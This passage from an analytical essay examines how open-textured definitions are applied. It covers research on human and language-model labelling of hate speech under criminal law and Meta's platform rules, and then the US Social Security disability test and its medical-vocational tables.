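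*Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found much less agreement among three experts with relevant training than the prosecutors had shown. The experts were a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a person with a master's degree in European law. They read 100 English tweets about immigrants and women, which crowdworkers had already labelled hateful, and judged whether each was open to prosecution under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom.

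| Law | Kappa, A and B | Kappa, B and C | Kappa, A and C | All three said yes | All three said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 4 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 9 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 8 | 59 |

The tweets were all hateful by the crowd's standard, but the experts unanimously considered fewer than one in ten open to prosecution under any of the laws. Some differences came from the statutes. The Italian law, for example, does not cover gender, which excluded most of the tweets about women. Others arose because the experts found it hard to tell whether a short text could incite violence.

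One disputed tweet demanded that "all" of an unnamed group be deported and added a hashtag calling for a wall. Two experts thought that neither the wording nor the demand necessarily showed a racial motive. The third considered when the tweet appeared, the political climate and the implied reference to the US-Mexico border, and concluded that it could be prosecuted. Korre and colleagues argue that neither view is necessarily wrong, because the instructions did not specify whether to consider background information.

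In the terms of the Rabat Plan, the third expert used context and the other two used only content. The experts disagreed about what evidence is relevant, so reading the tweet more carefully would not have resolved the disagreement. An instruction about what evidence to consider could, but whoever wrote it would be making a legal choice that affects every similar case.

Korre's experts differed from the prosecutors in ways that could explain the lower agreement. None of them was described as a practising prosecutor, and they worked from English translations of three countries' laws, while the prosecutors applied the one law they worked with. Case law and office practice can narrow a vague statute considerably, and the experts had to look up much of this. The study therefore shows that a statute's text and a legal education do not guarantee agreement, but it does not show that courts are as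 divided as these experts were.

### Definitions that someone can enforce

A third study, *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023), compared existing labels with rules that carry a penalty. Its eleven definitions came from Canada's criminal code, four provincial and territorial human rights codes, and five social media companies' policies. Ten law students labelled 488 posts from existing hate speech and toxicity datasets, with at least three students judging each post.

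Only 22 posts, or 4.5%, violated at least one of the eleven definitions, and the students considered another 28 unclear. In one post, labelled as implicit hate in an earlier dataset, a user asked how anybody could lend money to a person who might be deported at any time. The students considered this discriminatory but not hate speech, because it did not directly insult or dehumanise anyone.

Luo and colleagues then tested language models on a larger set, padded with obviously harmless posts. GPT-4, now several generations old, labelled about 92% of the posts correctly, but its macro-F1 was only 0.41. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each label, so the rare violations count as much as the many harmless posts.

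Even correct labels sometimes came with bad reasons. When a post described women as replaceable objects, GPT-4 rightly labelled it a violation but cited Canada's ban on advocating genocide as well as its ban on promoting hatred. A prosecutor has to charge a particular offence, so an explanation that cites both is of little use.

### Newer language models

Von Cossel's 2026 study tested six newer models, including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5 mini, on the posts that Zufall and colleagues collected. In the simplest test, the model was asked only whether a post was punishable under section 130(1). A longer prompt added the statute, definitions of its elements and instructions to work through them in order. In the third method, Rulemapping, the model answered a separate yes-or-no question about each element, and an ordinary program combined the answers. The table uses the 868 posts on which both laypeople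 agreed.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.28–0.37 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Prompt with legal materials | 0.29–0.49 | 0.69–1.00 |
| Rule tree, best three models | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Rule tree, other three models | 0.48–0.75 | 0.14–0.91 |

With either kind of prompt, the models found most of the punishable posts but also flagged many lawful ones. Von Cossel attributes this to "scope drift", in which a model treats offensive content as illegal. For example, most of the prompted models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, although a different subsection covers that offence. Models did not reliably apply the legal test even when they were given it. In the rule tree, the answers about each element determined the final label.

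Under the rule tree, one wrong "no" on a required element is enough to classify a punishable post as not punishable. GPT-5 mini found 97% of the punishable posts with the short prompt but only 14% with the rule tree.

The best results also come from the easier posts, since the comparison excluded the 132 posts on which the laypeople had disagreed. On a sample of 102 posts labelled by an expert, the precision of the same three models fell to between 0.53 and 0.62. That sample contained only nine punishable posts, so the figures are rough. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company that makes Rulemapping, so an independent test would be more convincing. These labels also cannot be used to test whether a model judges the public peace correctly, because Zufall and colleagues did not label that requirement.

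Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tested four open models on the related German offences of insult and defamation. They prompted the models to find criminal posts among 3,263 tweets, of which about 13% were criminal. The best configuration gave Gemma-4 26B the steps of the legal test and eight labelled examples. It found 74% of the criminal tweets, but more than half of the tweets it flagged were lawful. The other models, each in its best configuration, missed between 26% and 57% of the criminal tweets. Gnadt and colleagues consider such systems suitable for sorting posts before human review, but not for deciding alone.

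The much larger GPT-5.5 scored a macro-F1 of 0.44 when given only the section numbers and titles of the offences. The best Gemma configuration scored 0.73, and a crude program that copied the label of the most similar tweet scored 0.64. This shows that a powerful model without an explanation of the legal test can label "insult" very differently from labellers who apply their version of it. The score is little evidence of how well GPT-5.5 would apply the test if someone explained it.

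Explaining the test helped the open models on average. But Gnadt and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Florian Ludwig and colleagues, which found that for section 130, models did better with more abstract descriptions than with concrete legal detail. Neither result establishes how much law a prompt should contain, which may depend on the model.

Training on labelled cases has worked better than prompting. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, trained language models on the same kind of tweets and classified each tweet by a vote of nine versions. Because criminal examples were scarce, they added several hundred written by GPT-5.4. Their system reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 on the competition's 577 test tweets, where the best prompted system from Gnadt and colleagues scored 0.72.

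The trained system had an advantage because its training tweets came from the same right-wing extremist network as the test tweets, so it might do worse elsewhere. The labels also limit what its score can show, because the labellers had only the text of each tweet. They answered six yes-or-no questions about it, including whether freedom of expression outweighed the victim's right to honour. A court weighing those interests could ask what the victim had said first, but the system's training included no case in which the answer affected the label.

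## Hate speech in platform rules

A platform can remove a post under its own rules without having to establish a crime. These rules differ from the offence of inciting hatred in their purpose, scope and penalties, and in who can change them. The table compares section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code with the rule that Meta applies on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

| | German offence | Meta's rule |
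|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the public peace | Let people speak and connect without feeling attacked for who they are |
| Protected groups | National, racial, religious and ethnic groups and other sections of the population | People with any of ten characteristics, and migrants in part |
| Penalty | Three months to five years in prison | Removal of the post, sometimes limits on the account |
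| Who can change it | Parliament | The company |

Criminal law and platform rules also treat doubt differently. A criminal court must acquit if it cannot tell whether a speaker meant to incite hatred, whereas Meta may remove a post containing a slur if it cannot tell whether the user was condemning the slur or endorsing it. Removing a post despite such doubt is easier to defend when the user loses only the post. Because of this difference, even a classifier that identified the criminal offence perfectly would be poor at applying Meta's rule.

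Facebook's rule covered more speech than the criminal law from the start. According to The Future of Free Speech (2023), a think tank that advocates free expression, the first version forbade "singling out" people on the basis of nine characteristics. That is a much lower threshold than the incitement covered by the international treaty. A year later, Facebook narrowed the rule slightly by replacing "singling out" with "attacks".

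Criminal laws vary by country, but a platform mostly uses one rule everywhere. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) collected definitions from laws, dictionaries, research papers and platforms. The platform policies were the same text translated into different languages. Meta asks European users who think a post breaks their national law to file a separate legal request, so one post can receive two labels, one under Meta's rules and one under national law.

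### Protected characteristics and attacks

Meta's current policy, *Hateful Conduct*, bans direct attacks on people because of a protected characteristic. The ten characteristics are race, caste, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. A moderator therefore mainly has to decide whether the post targets people for one of these characteristics and whether it contains a listed type of attack.

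The policy sorts attacks into two tiers. Tier 1 includes comparing people to insects or microbes, calling them violent criminals, hoping they die, and using slurs against them. It also includes certain stereotypes, such as Holocaust denial. Tier 2 includes calls for exclusion, insults about character or intelligence, and targeted cursing. The policy protects migrants and refugees only from Tier 1 attacks. A post that compares migrants to cockroaches breaks the rule, but a post that demands a ban on all migrants does not, unless it singles out a nationality or another protected group.

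Breaking the rule up this way replaces one large judgment with many smaller ones, some of which are still open-textured. Meta introduces many of its examples with "including but not limited to", so they work like the core cases of Hart's "vehicle", and a moderator has to decide what resembles them closely enough. Meta also defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", and moderators can't determine whether a word does that by looking it up in a dictionary.

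Meta prohibits attacks on ideas and practices, as opposed to people, only if they are likely to contribute to imminent harm. To judge this, it considers whether an election or conflict has raised tensions, whether the group concerned has recently suffered violence, and sometimes whether the speaker holds a position of authority. These considerations resemble the Rabat factors of context, likelihood and speaker. Meta lists this rule separately, as one that moderators need extra information to enforce.

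The label also depends on where the words appear. Meta bans slurs from ads in every context, so a quoted slur that is allowed in a post can be forbidden in an ad.

### A change of wording in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta renamed its "hate speech" policy "hateful conduct" and rewrote much of it. The previous version, from February 2024, banned calling people "mentally ill" or "abnormal" because of any protected characteristic. The new version still bans insults about mental illness, but allows allegations of "mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". The same post calling gay people mentally ill broke the old rule and complies with the new one, though its effect on readers has not changed.

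Meta says it allows such language because people use it in political and religious debate. That reason does not explain why the exception covers only gender and sexual orientation. People also argue about religion in those debates, but calling members of a religion mentally ill still breaks the rule.

In the revision, Meta also dropped "I hate" and "I despise" from its list of banned expressions, along with comparisons of women to household objects. It tightened the rule on political exclusion to cover calls to imprison a protected group. Meta's log lists 25 versions of the policy between May 2018 and February 2024, or about one every three months.

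A revision like this can make a classifier less accurate even if the classifier itself hasn't changed. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts, of which 900 break the old rule, so its precision is 90%. If 150 of those 900 are insults that the new rule allows, precision immediately falls to 75%. Some of the old training labels are also now wrong, and someone has to find and relabel the affected posts. A company that prompts a language model can replace the text of the rule instead, but this works only if the model follows the new text.

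### Quotation, reclaimed slurs, irony and coded terms

Meta allows people to repeat hateful language to condemn or report it, if their intention is clear. In 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, ruled on a case in which Meta had failed to apply this exception. An Indigenous North American artist had posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional beaded belt, made in response to the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school in Canada. The work's title, "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", echoed a slogan that officials had used to justify forcing Indigenous children to assimilate.

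Meta's automated system flagged the post as potential hate speech, and a moderator removed it. When the artist appealed, a second moderator upheld the removal. Meta restored the post only after the Board selected the case, and the Board found that the removal was wrong. The title alone looks like a call for killing, but the rest of the post explained it. Both moderators had that explanation and still made the same mistake as the automated system.

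Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because a platform often doesn't know whether the writer belongs to the group the slur refers to, and the post may not show it. Meta allows slurs that people use about themselves or "in an empowering way". *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) discusses a post that called people dirty and used a racial slur in a variant common among Black speakers. The dataset labelled the post "not hateful", which the paper regards as a clear mistake. That may be right, but the labellers may instead have taken the writer to be Black and the remark to be a casual complaint, and the text doesn't establish who wrote it.

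A reader may understand every word of an ironic comment and still not know what the writer is attacking. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. One comment said that we take people as they are and not as they should be, then added a sarcastic emoji and the word *Leitkultur*, a term for the culture that immigrants are expected to adopt. The writer might have been mocking tolerance or the demand to assimilate. Classifiers trained on human labels and on two language models' labels all chose the same reading, with confidence between 88% and 94%, but the human majority chose differently.

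People use coded terms to mean something the words don't literally say. Around 2016, antisemites began putting triple brackets around Jewish people's names online, and many Jewish users responded by putting the brackets around their own names. A list that treated the brackets as a sign of hatred would have flagged both groups. Meta says it treats some words as stand-ins for protected groups "based on local nuance", so someone has to keep learning the local codes.

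### Error or information

Labellers often disagree about cases like these. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues described two ways to treat this disagreement, which they called prescriptive and descriptive. In the prescriptive approach, labellers are meant to apply one specified view, so disagreement shows that the instructions are incomplete or that somebody has not followed them, and the remedy is better instructions. In the descriptive approach, labellers report their own judgments, so a three-to-two split is information about the post that a majority vote would discard.

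A platform has to leave a post up or take it down, so it needs a prescriptive rule, but it can still use disagreement among labellers. A post that divides them is a good candidate for human review, and if most of the people who find a post hateful belong to the group it mentions, the company may have reason to reconsider the rule. A majority vote among a few similar people hides such disagreement. Hakimi and colleagues' six labellers, for example, all lived in Germany and were predominantly white.

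Language models could in principle predict where people will disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of people would apply a label to a text, using five datasets, one of them about hate speech. On the most disputed texts, models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers beat ordinary chat models in only 9 of 50 comparisons.

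For hate speech the difference was small. The reasoning models' estimates were off by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for chat models told to think step by step and 23 for chat models that answered directly. The overall result probably arose because the reasoning models treated a descriptive question as a prescriptive one. When Ni and colleagues read a sample of answers, they found that in 85% of cases the reasoning models focused on the guideline and answered as if everyone would apply it in the same way.

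### Detailed written definitions

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes an attempt at the technology company Cisco to remove disagreement over labels. Each category of harmful content has its own long document, called a constitution. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines, with required elements, exclusions and worked examples. Several language models apply the document to the same conversations. Where the models disagree, an AI tool finds the ambiguous passage and drafts a correction, which a person accepts or rejects.

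Berlin and Swanda compared three people with three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) on 392 test conversations, with all six using the same documents. The table shows how often each group of three was not unanimous about a user's intent.

| Category | People, per 1,000 | Models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |

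The models agreed more often in every category, but for hate speech the difference is about nine split decisions against five. The large gap is in non-violent crime, a broad category that runs from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing. Berlin and Swanda found that people often failed to apply the document. For instance, they flagged death threats with no identifiable target or filed a conversation under a neighbouring category. These are mistakes rather than reasonable disagreements about a concept, so the prescriptive diagnosis seems correct on this point.

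A second test used real conversations with ChatGPT to compare the long constitutions with one-paragraph definitions. With the constitutions, disagreement between models fell 57-fold for harassment, the headline result, and about 1.5-fold to 7-fold for hate speech. For example, GPT-5.4 and Opus disagreed about hateful content in 12.1 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph and 1.9 with the constitution.

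Some of the gain may come from narrower categories. The long documents exclude, for example, fiction with no real target and hostility towards the AI. When a definition excludes more, models answer "no" more often and have fewer positive cases to disagree about. The harassment sample had as few as 16 positives under its constitution. Reporting Cohen's kappa would have helped to distinguish better understanding from the effect of a narrower category.

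The three leading models still disagreed 191 times across the three categories, which is good evidence of open texture. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that, in most cases, the models had relied on different provisions, all of them real. More than 20 of the disagreements involved a conflict between a rule about the presence of slurs and an exclusion for educational use. A person could settle these cases only by already having a view of how suspicious to be of the user. The documents described the level of suspicion with words such as "high" and "moderate", which the models interpreted differently.

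### Separating the rater from the comment

If one labeller flags 30% of comments and another flags 20%, they may disagree about which comments are hateful, or they may agree on the order and draw the line in different places. Rasch scaling, a method from educational testing, separates these possibilities. In the version that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used, each labeller answers several questions about a comment on a scale such as "disagree" to "strongly agree". The model then estimates how likely the labeller is to choose one answer over the next one down:

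log odds = hatefulness of comment − difficulty of question − severity of rater − threshold of answer

"Severity" is confusing here because a severe rater is reluctant to flag. Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1.5, the question has a difficulty of 1 and the threshold is 0. A rater with a severity of 0 has log odds of 0.5 and chooses the higher answer 62% of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 has log odds of −0.5 and chooses it 38% of the time. Their probabilities differ even though the model assigns the comment the same hatefulness for both.

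Sachdeva and Boudol used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had labelled by answering ten questions, ranging from a comment's sentiment to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol put the same questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. They were especially likely to answer "yes" when asked whether a comment was hate speech overall, but generally less likely than expected to do so on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models seem to have interpreted the specific questions literally and applied the general label broadly, much as the prompted models in von Cossel's study treated offensive posts as criminal.

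The models and the people ranked the comments in nearly the same order (the rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means identical order). A platform could therefore correct part of the difference between them by moving its threshold, but not all of it, because the models' readiness to flag also depended on which group a comment targeted. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and most of them flagged comments about gay people less readily.

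Raters can agree well with each other on a scale whose steps have no consistent meaning. On the violence question, the models agreed well, at 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. But a comment should have to be more violent to get "strongly agree" than to get "agree", and the models' answers did not keep to this order. People's answers to the genocide question had failed in the same way, so the dataset's creators had reduced it to two options.

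### Changing how the question is asked

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) kept the definition of hate speech fixed and changed only how the label was requested. Seven models each labelled 3,000 tweets three times under each of 12 designs. The designs varied in whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, whether it also labelled offensive language in the same request, and whether it had to state its confidence. Any of these choices would look reasonable in a research paper or a moderation system.

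| Comparison | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Same model, same design, repeated | 0.91 |
| Same model, different design | 0.76 |
| Model and human majority | 0.54 |

The models labeled between 14.5% (435) and 53.0% (1,590) of the tweets as hate speech, depending on the model and the design. The choice of model made the largest difference. GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6%, while the older GPT-4o-mini averaged 39.8%. Showing six tweets at once raised the figure for three models and lowered it for four, so there is no simple way to correct for the design.

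Task design also affects how people label. In an earlier experiment with the same tweets, the share that people labelled as hate speech varied across five versions of the task with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points for the models across the six designs that did not ask for confidence. This comparison is rough because people and models were given different versions. Reiter and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence predicted its own later answers much better than it predicted human labels. A platform that sends only low-confidence posts to moderators would miss many of the posts on which people and the model differ.

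### Checklists

Asking several narrow questions can make the answer depend less on a model's general idea of hate. Hakimi and colleagues first asked people one question, whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, and agreement was very low (kappa = 0.175). They then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement on the final label rose to 0.43–0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha), though the measure and the samples differed.

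The split changed the model's labels as well. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of 25,974 comments hostile when asked one question and 21.8% when asked two. The second figure is close to the 21.7% that people found in their own sample. According to Hakimi and colleagues, the single question had encouraged a shortcut in which any negative remark near a word about immigration counted as hostility.

Girón and colleagues used a checklist of ten questions, covering slurs, dehumanisation, threats and whether the writer endorses the message or is quoting it. A language model answers each question separately, and a decision tree trained on existing labels combines the answers. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For Mistral 24B, one of the two largest models they tested, AUC rose from 0.63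 with a direct prompt to 0.80 with the checklist on one dataset, and from 0.69 to 0.80 on another. The comparison somewhat favours the checklist, because its tree was trained on labelled posts and its prompts contained examples, while the direct prompt had neither.

A tree that uses a checklist may not apply it as a legal test. The question of whether a post targets a protected group had little influence on Girón and colleagues' trees. They suggest the other answers made it redundant, since a dehumanising post nearly always has a target. Giving the question little weight is sensible if the aim is to reproduce labels. Under Meta's rule, however, every violation must involve a protected characteristic, so a tree that seldom checks for one can wrongly flag a vicious attack on landlords. In the tree that Zufall and colleagues built from the Framework Decision, a missing condition always blocks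 the label.

### Does agreement show that the concept has been captured?

The case for trusting the models' agreement is strongest for platform rules. Meta writes its own rule, so once it has decided that a certain insult is allowed, no court has a better reading. When people apply the rule inconsistently, they treat similar users differently, so three models that apply it the same way are an improvement. If labellers disagree mainly because they cannot keep 300 lines in mind, their disagreement is not evidence that the models' labels leave out part of the concept.

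But models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Hakimi and colleagues compared four combinations of model and prompt, and all four labelled comments about border control hostile 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did. So few comments were about this topic that it had almost no effect on the overall scores. Adding more models to the vote would have made the result look more certain without making it more accurate. In the wampum belt case, the automated system and two moderators also agreed on a decision that was wrong under Meta's own exception.

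Agreement therefore shows that different labellers give the same label to the same posts. Whether the label captures the rule is a separate question, called construct validity. A researcher could test this by giving the models the same set of posts with Meta's policy from before and after January 2025. Their labels should change for posts that call gay people mentally ill and stay the same for posts that say this about a religious group. Models that gave identical labels under both versions could agree perfectly with each other while ignoring the policy's text. Passing the test would show that the models follow Meta's rule, but would not be evidence that Meta has defined hatred correctly.

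## Disability as inability to work

A benefits agency has to apply the definition of disability that legislators wrote, whereas a platform can rewrite a rule that its moderators find hard to apply. The agency's mistakes can leave people with no income when they cannot work. The United States Social Security Administration (SSA) has spent decades making such a definition workable, and it now uses software at several points in the process.

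SSA runs two disability programmes. Social Security Disability Insurance pays people who have worked and paid payroll tax, while Supplemental Security Income pays people with little money, including disabled children. Adults must meet the same medical and work-related conditions in both. The National Academy of Social Insurance's report *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025) puts the number of claims at about 2.2 million a year.

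### What counts as disability

Under the regulation in the Social Security Administration's *Definition of Disability*, adults are disabled if they cannot do "any substantial gainful activity" because of a "medically determinable" physical or mental impairment. The impairment must have lasted, or be likely to last, at least 12 months, or be likely to cause death.

The definition concerns what people can do, not whether they can find a job. The statute, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), covers only people who cannot do any substantial work that exists in the national economy, given their age, education and experience. Such work counts even if there is none where they live, there is no vacancy or no employer would hire them. A former miner who could do a desk job may therefore not qualify as disabled, even if no office nearby is hiring.

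A medical diagnosis does not settle whether someone can work either, because the same illness can leave one person able to work and another unable to. The GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, analysed appeals that judges decided between 2007 and 2015. Judges granted benefits to 80% of claimants whose main impairment was multiple sclerosis and 44% of those with asthma as their main impairment. A diagnosis is therefore a useful proxy feature, but a classifier that relied on it alone would disagree with the judges in about a fifth of the multiple sclerosis cases.

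Social Security's disability programmes pay only for total disability. A worker whose injury halves their wages gets no disability benefits if they can still do substantial work. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, rates disabilities as percentages and compensates veterans for partial ones.

Disability means something different in anti-discrimination law. The Americans with Disabilities Act does not require an inability to work, so a wheelchair user with a full-time job can qualify. The Act also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, which SSA does not consider when it decides whether someone can work. For this reason the Supreme Court held in *Cleveland v. Policy Management Systems* (1999) that claiming Social Security disability benefits does not automatically prevent someone from suing an employer under the Act. A classifier trained on labels from one of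 these laws would misclassify some people under the other.

### The five steps

In slides for the National Academies' workshop *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026), which SSA sponsored, SSA staff described how the agency applies the definition. It goes through five steps in order and stops as soon as one settles the claim.

| Step | Question | Result | Closer to a rule or a standard? |
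|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the claimant doing substantial work? | Refused if yes | Rule |
| 2 | Is there a severe impairment that lasts long enough? | Refused if no | Mostly a standard |
| 3 | Does it meet or equal a listed impairment? | Granted if yes | Rule for "meet", standard for "equal" |
| 4 | Can the claimant still do their past work? | Refused if yes | Standard |
| 5 | Can the claimant adjust to other work? | Refused if yes, granted if no | Rule where the tables apply, otherwise a standard |

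In step 1, the agency has replaced the word "substantial" with a number. In 2026 the earnings limit is $1,690 a month, or $2,830 for blind people. Step 2 also contains a number, 12 months, but an examiner often has to predict whether an illness will last that long. An impairment is severe if it "significantly limits" a person's ability to do basic work activities, and no number defines "significantly".

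Step 3 uses the Listing of Impairments, which describes conditions in each major body system that SSA considers severe enough to prevent any gainful work. The listings resemble the core of Hart's "vehicle", since claims that meet them plainly succeed. SSA never refuses a claim merely because the impairment is not listed, so the later steps deal with the penumbra of less clear cases.

Steps 4 and 5 call for the most judgment. According to GAO, the share of disability decisions that SSA made at these steps rose from 29% in 2000 to 49% in 2014.

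Before step 4, an examiner or judge assesses the claimant's residual functional capacity, the most a person can still do in a work setting despite their limitations. They might find that someone can lift 20 pounds, stand for six hours a day and follow simple instructions, but cannot climb ladders. They must consider every established impairment, including those that would not be severe on their own.

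Much of the test's difficulty lies in this assessment. A medical record may show how far a patient can bend, but seldom how long they could stand at a till five days a week. The assessor has to infer that from test results, doctors' opinions and the claimant's own account.

### The medical-vocational tables

Until 1978, SSA relied on vocational experts to say whether a claimant could do other work. Critics complained that these experts treated similar claimants differently. The agency then published tables that combine residual functional capacity, age, education and work experience. Each row gives an outcome, so the tables convert part of the standard in step 5 into rules.

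The Social Security Administration's (SSA) *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404* groups these rules by the heaviest work a claimant can sustain. Sedentary work involves lifting up to 10 pounds, and light work up to 20. SSA's *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2014) reports that when the agency published the tables, it had identified about 200 unskilled occupations that were sedentary and about 1,600 that were sedentary or light. A claimant whose capacity falls from light to sedentary work therefore loses about 1,400 of the 1,600, or 88%.

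Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid whose case reached the Supreme Court, applied for benefits in 1979 because of a back condition and high blood pressure. An agency judge did not accept the high blood pressure as an impairment, because the record did not document it and medication seemed to control it. Her back condition was not serious enough to qualify her at step 3, but it prevented her from returning to work as a maid, so her claim reached step 5.

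The judge found that Campbell could do light work, was 52, had a limited education and had done only unskilled jobs. The tables class people aged 50 to 54 as "closely approaching advanced age". Rule 202.10 matched these findings. Under that rule, enough suitable jobs existed, so Campbell was not disabled, although changing a single finding would have reversed the result.

| Claimant | Outcome under the tables |
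|---|---|
| Campbell as the judge described her | Not disabled |
| The same, but aged 55 | Disabled |
| The same, but able to do only sedentary work | Disabled |
| The same, but illiterate | Disabled |

At the time, being unable to communicate in English had the same effect in this part of the tables as being illiterate. Campbell, who was born in Panama, had difficulty speaking and writing English but could read and understand it fairly well. Someone had to decide whether that counted as being able to communicate. The tables made the last step mechanical, but the findings that went into them still involved open-textured questions.

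The medical-vocational guidelines also do not cover everyone. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Listing of Medical–Vocational Guidelines in appendix 2*, a row settles a claim only if every finding matches it. Otherwise, the decision-maker must weigh all the relevant facts. Judges must also avoid applying the age categories "mechanically" in borderline cases, so a claimant a few weeks short of 55 may be treated as 55.

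### Two Supreme Court decisions

A federal appeals court ruled for Campbell because SSA had not identified specific jobs that she could do. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed and upheld the tables. It reasoned that Congress had given the agency unusually broad authority to make rules, and that step 5 involves two questions. The first is what a particular claimant can do, which depends on individual evidence, and claimants still had a hearing about that. The second is which jobs exist in the national economy, which does not vary from one claimant to the next.

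The agency could therefore settle the general question once, through public rule-making, instead of hearing experts on it in every case. About 2.3 million people claimed disability benefits in 1981, and the Court thought the need for efficiency was obvious. It also relied on claimants being able to offer evidence that the tables did not fit them.

This reasoning is convincing for the number of jobs, but less so for age. No count of jobs shows that a 55-year-old cannot adapt to work that a 54-year-old can. The age categories rest on a judgment about how much older workers should have to adapt. One appeals court had already found the tables' treatment of age arbitrary, but the Supreme Court noted that Campbell's case did not raise that issue.

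The age rules remain politically contested. In 2025 SSA planned a revision that, according to press reports, would have removed age from the test and abolished the tables. Empire Justice Center's *Disability Law News* (2026), a newsletter for claimants' advocates, cites an estimate that the changes would have cut the number of eligible older adults by 30%. SSA dropped the plan after protests and never published the text.

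In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the Supreme Court rejected a more rigid test that SSA had applied to children. The statute then covered children with impairments of "comparable severity" to those that would disable an adult, but SSA granted a child's claim only if the impairment met or equalled a listing. Adults whose impairments did not meet or equal a listing could still qualify by showing that they were unable to work, while children had no other way to qualify.

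The Court held that this was not comparable treatment. The listings were stricter than the statute because they described conditions that prevent any gainful work, while adults only had to be unable to do substantial work. They also omitted many childhood conditions, and the agency's way of judging equivalence left out the overall effect of a child's impairments. SSA argued that it could not assess children individually because they do not work. The Court answered that the agency could examine how an impairment affects a child's ability to do what children of the same age normally do.

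The decisions allow an agency to use fixed rules for general facts, but not to treat a list of clear cases as the whole of a broader category. A classifier that recognised only listed impairments would repeat SSA's mistake in *Zebley*, even if it recognised them perfectly.

Congress changed the definition of disability for children in 1996 to require "marked and severe functional limitations". A child can now qualify without a listed impairment by having a "marked" limitation in two of six areas, such as learning or moving about, or an "extreme" limitation in one. The agency defines "marked" as seriously limited and "extreme" as very seriously limited, so an examiner still has to judge how serious each limitation is before applying the counting rule.

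### Claims that are hard to fit into the test

Some illnesses, such as Giovanni Nunez's chronic panic disorder, come and go. Five medical professionals thought that the disorder at least moderately limited Nunez's concentration and attendance. A judge within the agency still found Nunez capable of unskilled work and included no specific limit on staying on task or attending regularly. In late 2025 a federal appeals court sent the case back because the judge had not accounted for this evidence, the Empire Justice Center reports.

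A vocational expert had testified that nobody could keep a job if they were off task for more than 10% of the day (48 minutes in an eight-hour day) or absent more than one day a month. By this measure, a person who misses two of 21 working days in a month cannot keep a job, even though they are well enough to attend 90% of the time. A tool that scored the person's typical day would overlook these absences. Another expert might have set different limits.

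The tables would not have settled a claim based only on panic disorder. According to *Practitioner Toolkit Social Security Disability Grid Rules by Age for Vocational Experts*, they give no outcome for people whose impairments do not directly affect physical abilities such as sitting, standing, walking and lifting. For many mental illnesses, the decision-maker therefore has to make an open-ended judgment at the step where the law otherwise relies most on fixed rules.

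Claims based on pain raise a problem earlier, at step 2. SSA requires objective medical evidence that an impairment exists, meaning signs a clinician has observed or laboratory findings. It does not accept a claimant's description of symptoms, a diagnosis or a doctor's opinion as proof. Once objective evidence establishes an impairment, the agency considers all relevant evidence, including the claimant's account of the pain.

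Suppose two people have equally disabling back pain, but only one has a scan that shows a damaged disc. Because of the scan, assessors can consider that person's account of the pain when they decide what the person can do. The other person's claim fails, however credible their account, unless a clinician finds some other sign. Requiring a scan or clinical sign protects the programme from invented complaints, but it excludes some people who cannot work. The requirement is also harder to meet for people without health insurance, who may have few medical records.

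Combined impairments are difficult because several moderate limitations can add up to an inability to work. A bad back, arthritic hands and depression might each rule out 60% of the 1,600 sedentary and light occupations. If the three effects are independent, the back leaves 640 occupations, the hands leave 256 of those, and the depression leaves about 102. A tool that scored each diagnosis separately would find 640 occupations every time and could miss the combined effect. The assessment of residual functional capacity is supposed to account for this effect, because it covers all the impairments together.

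### How much judges differ

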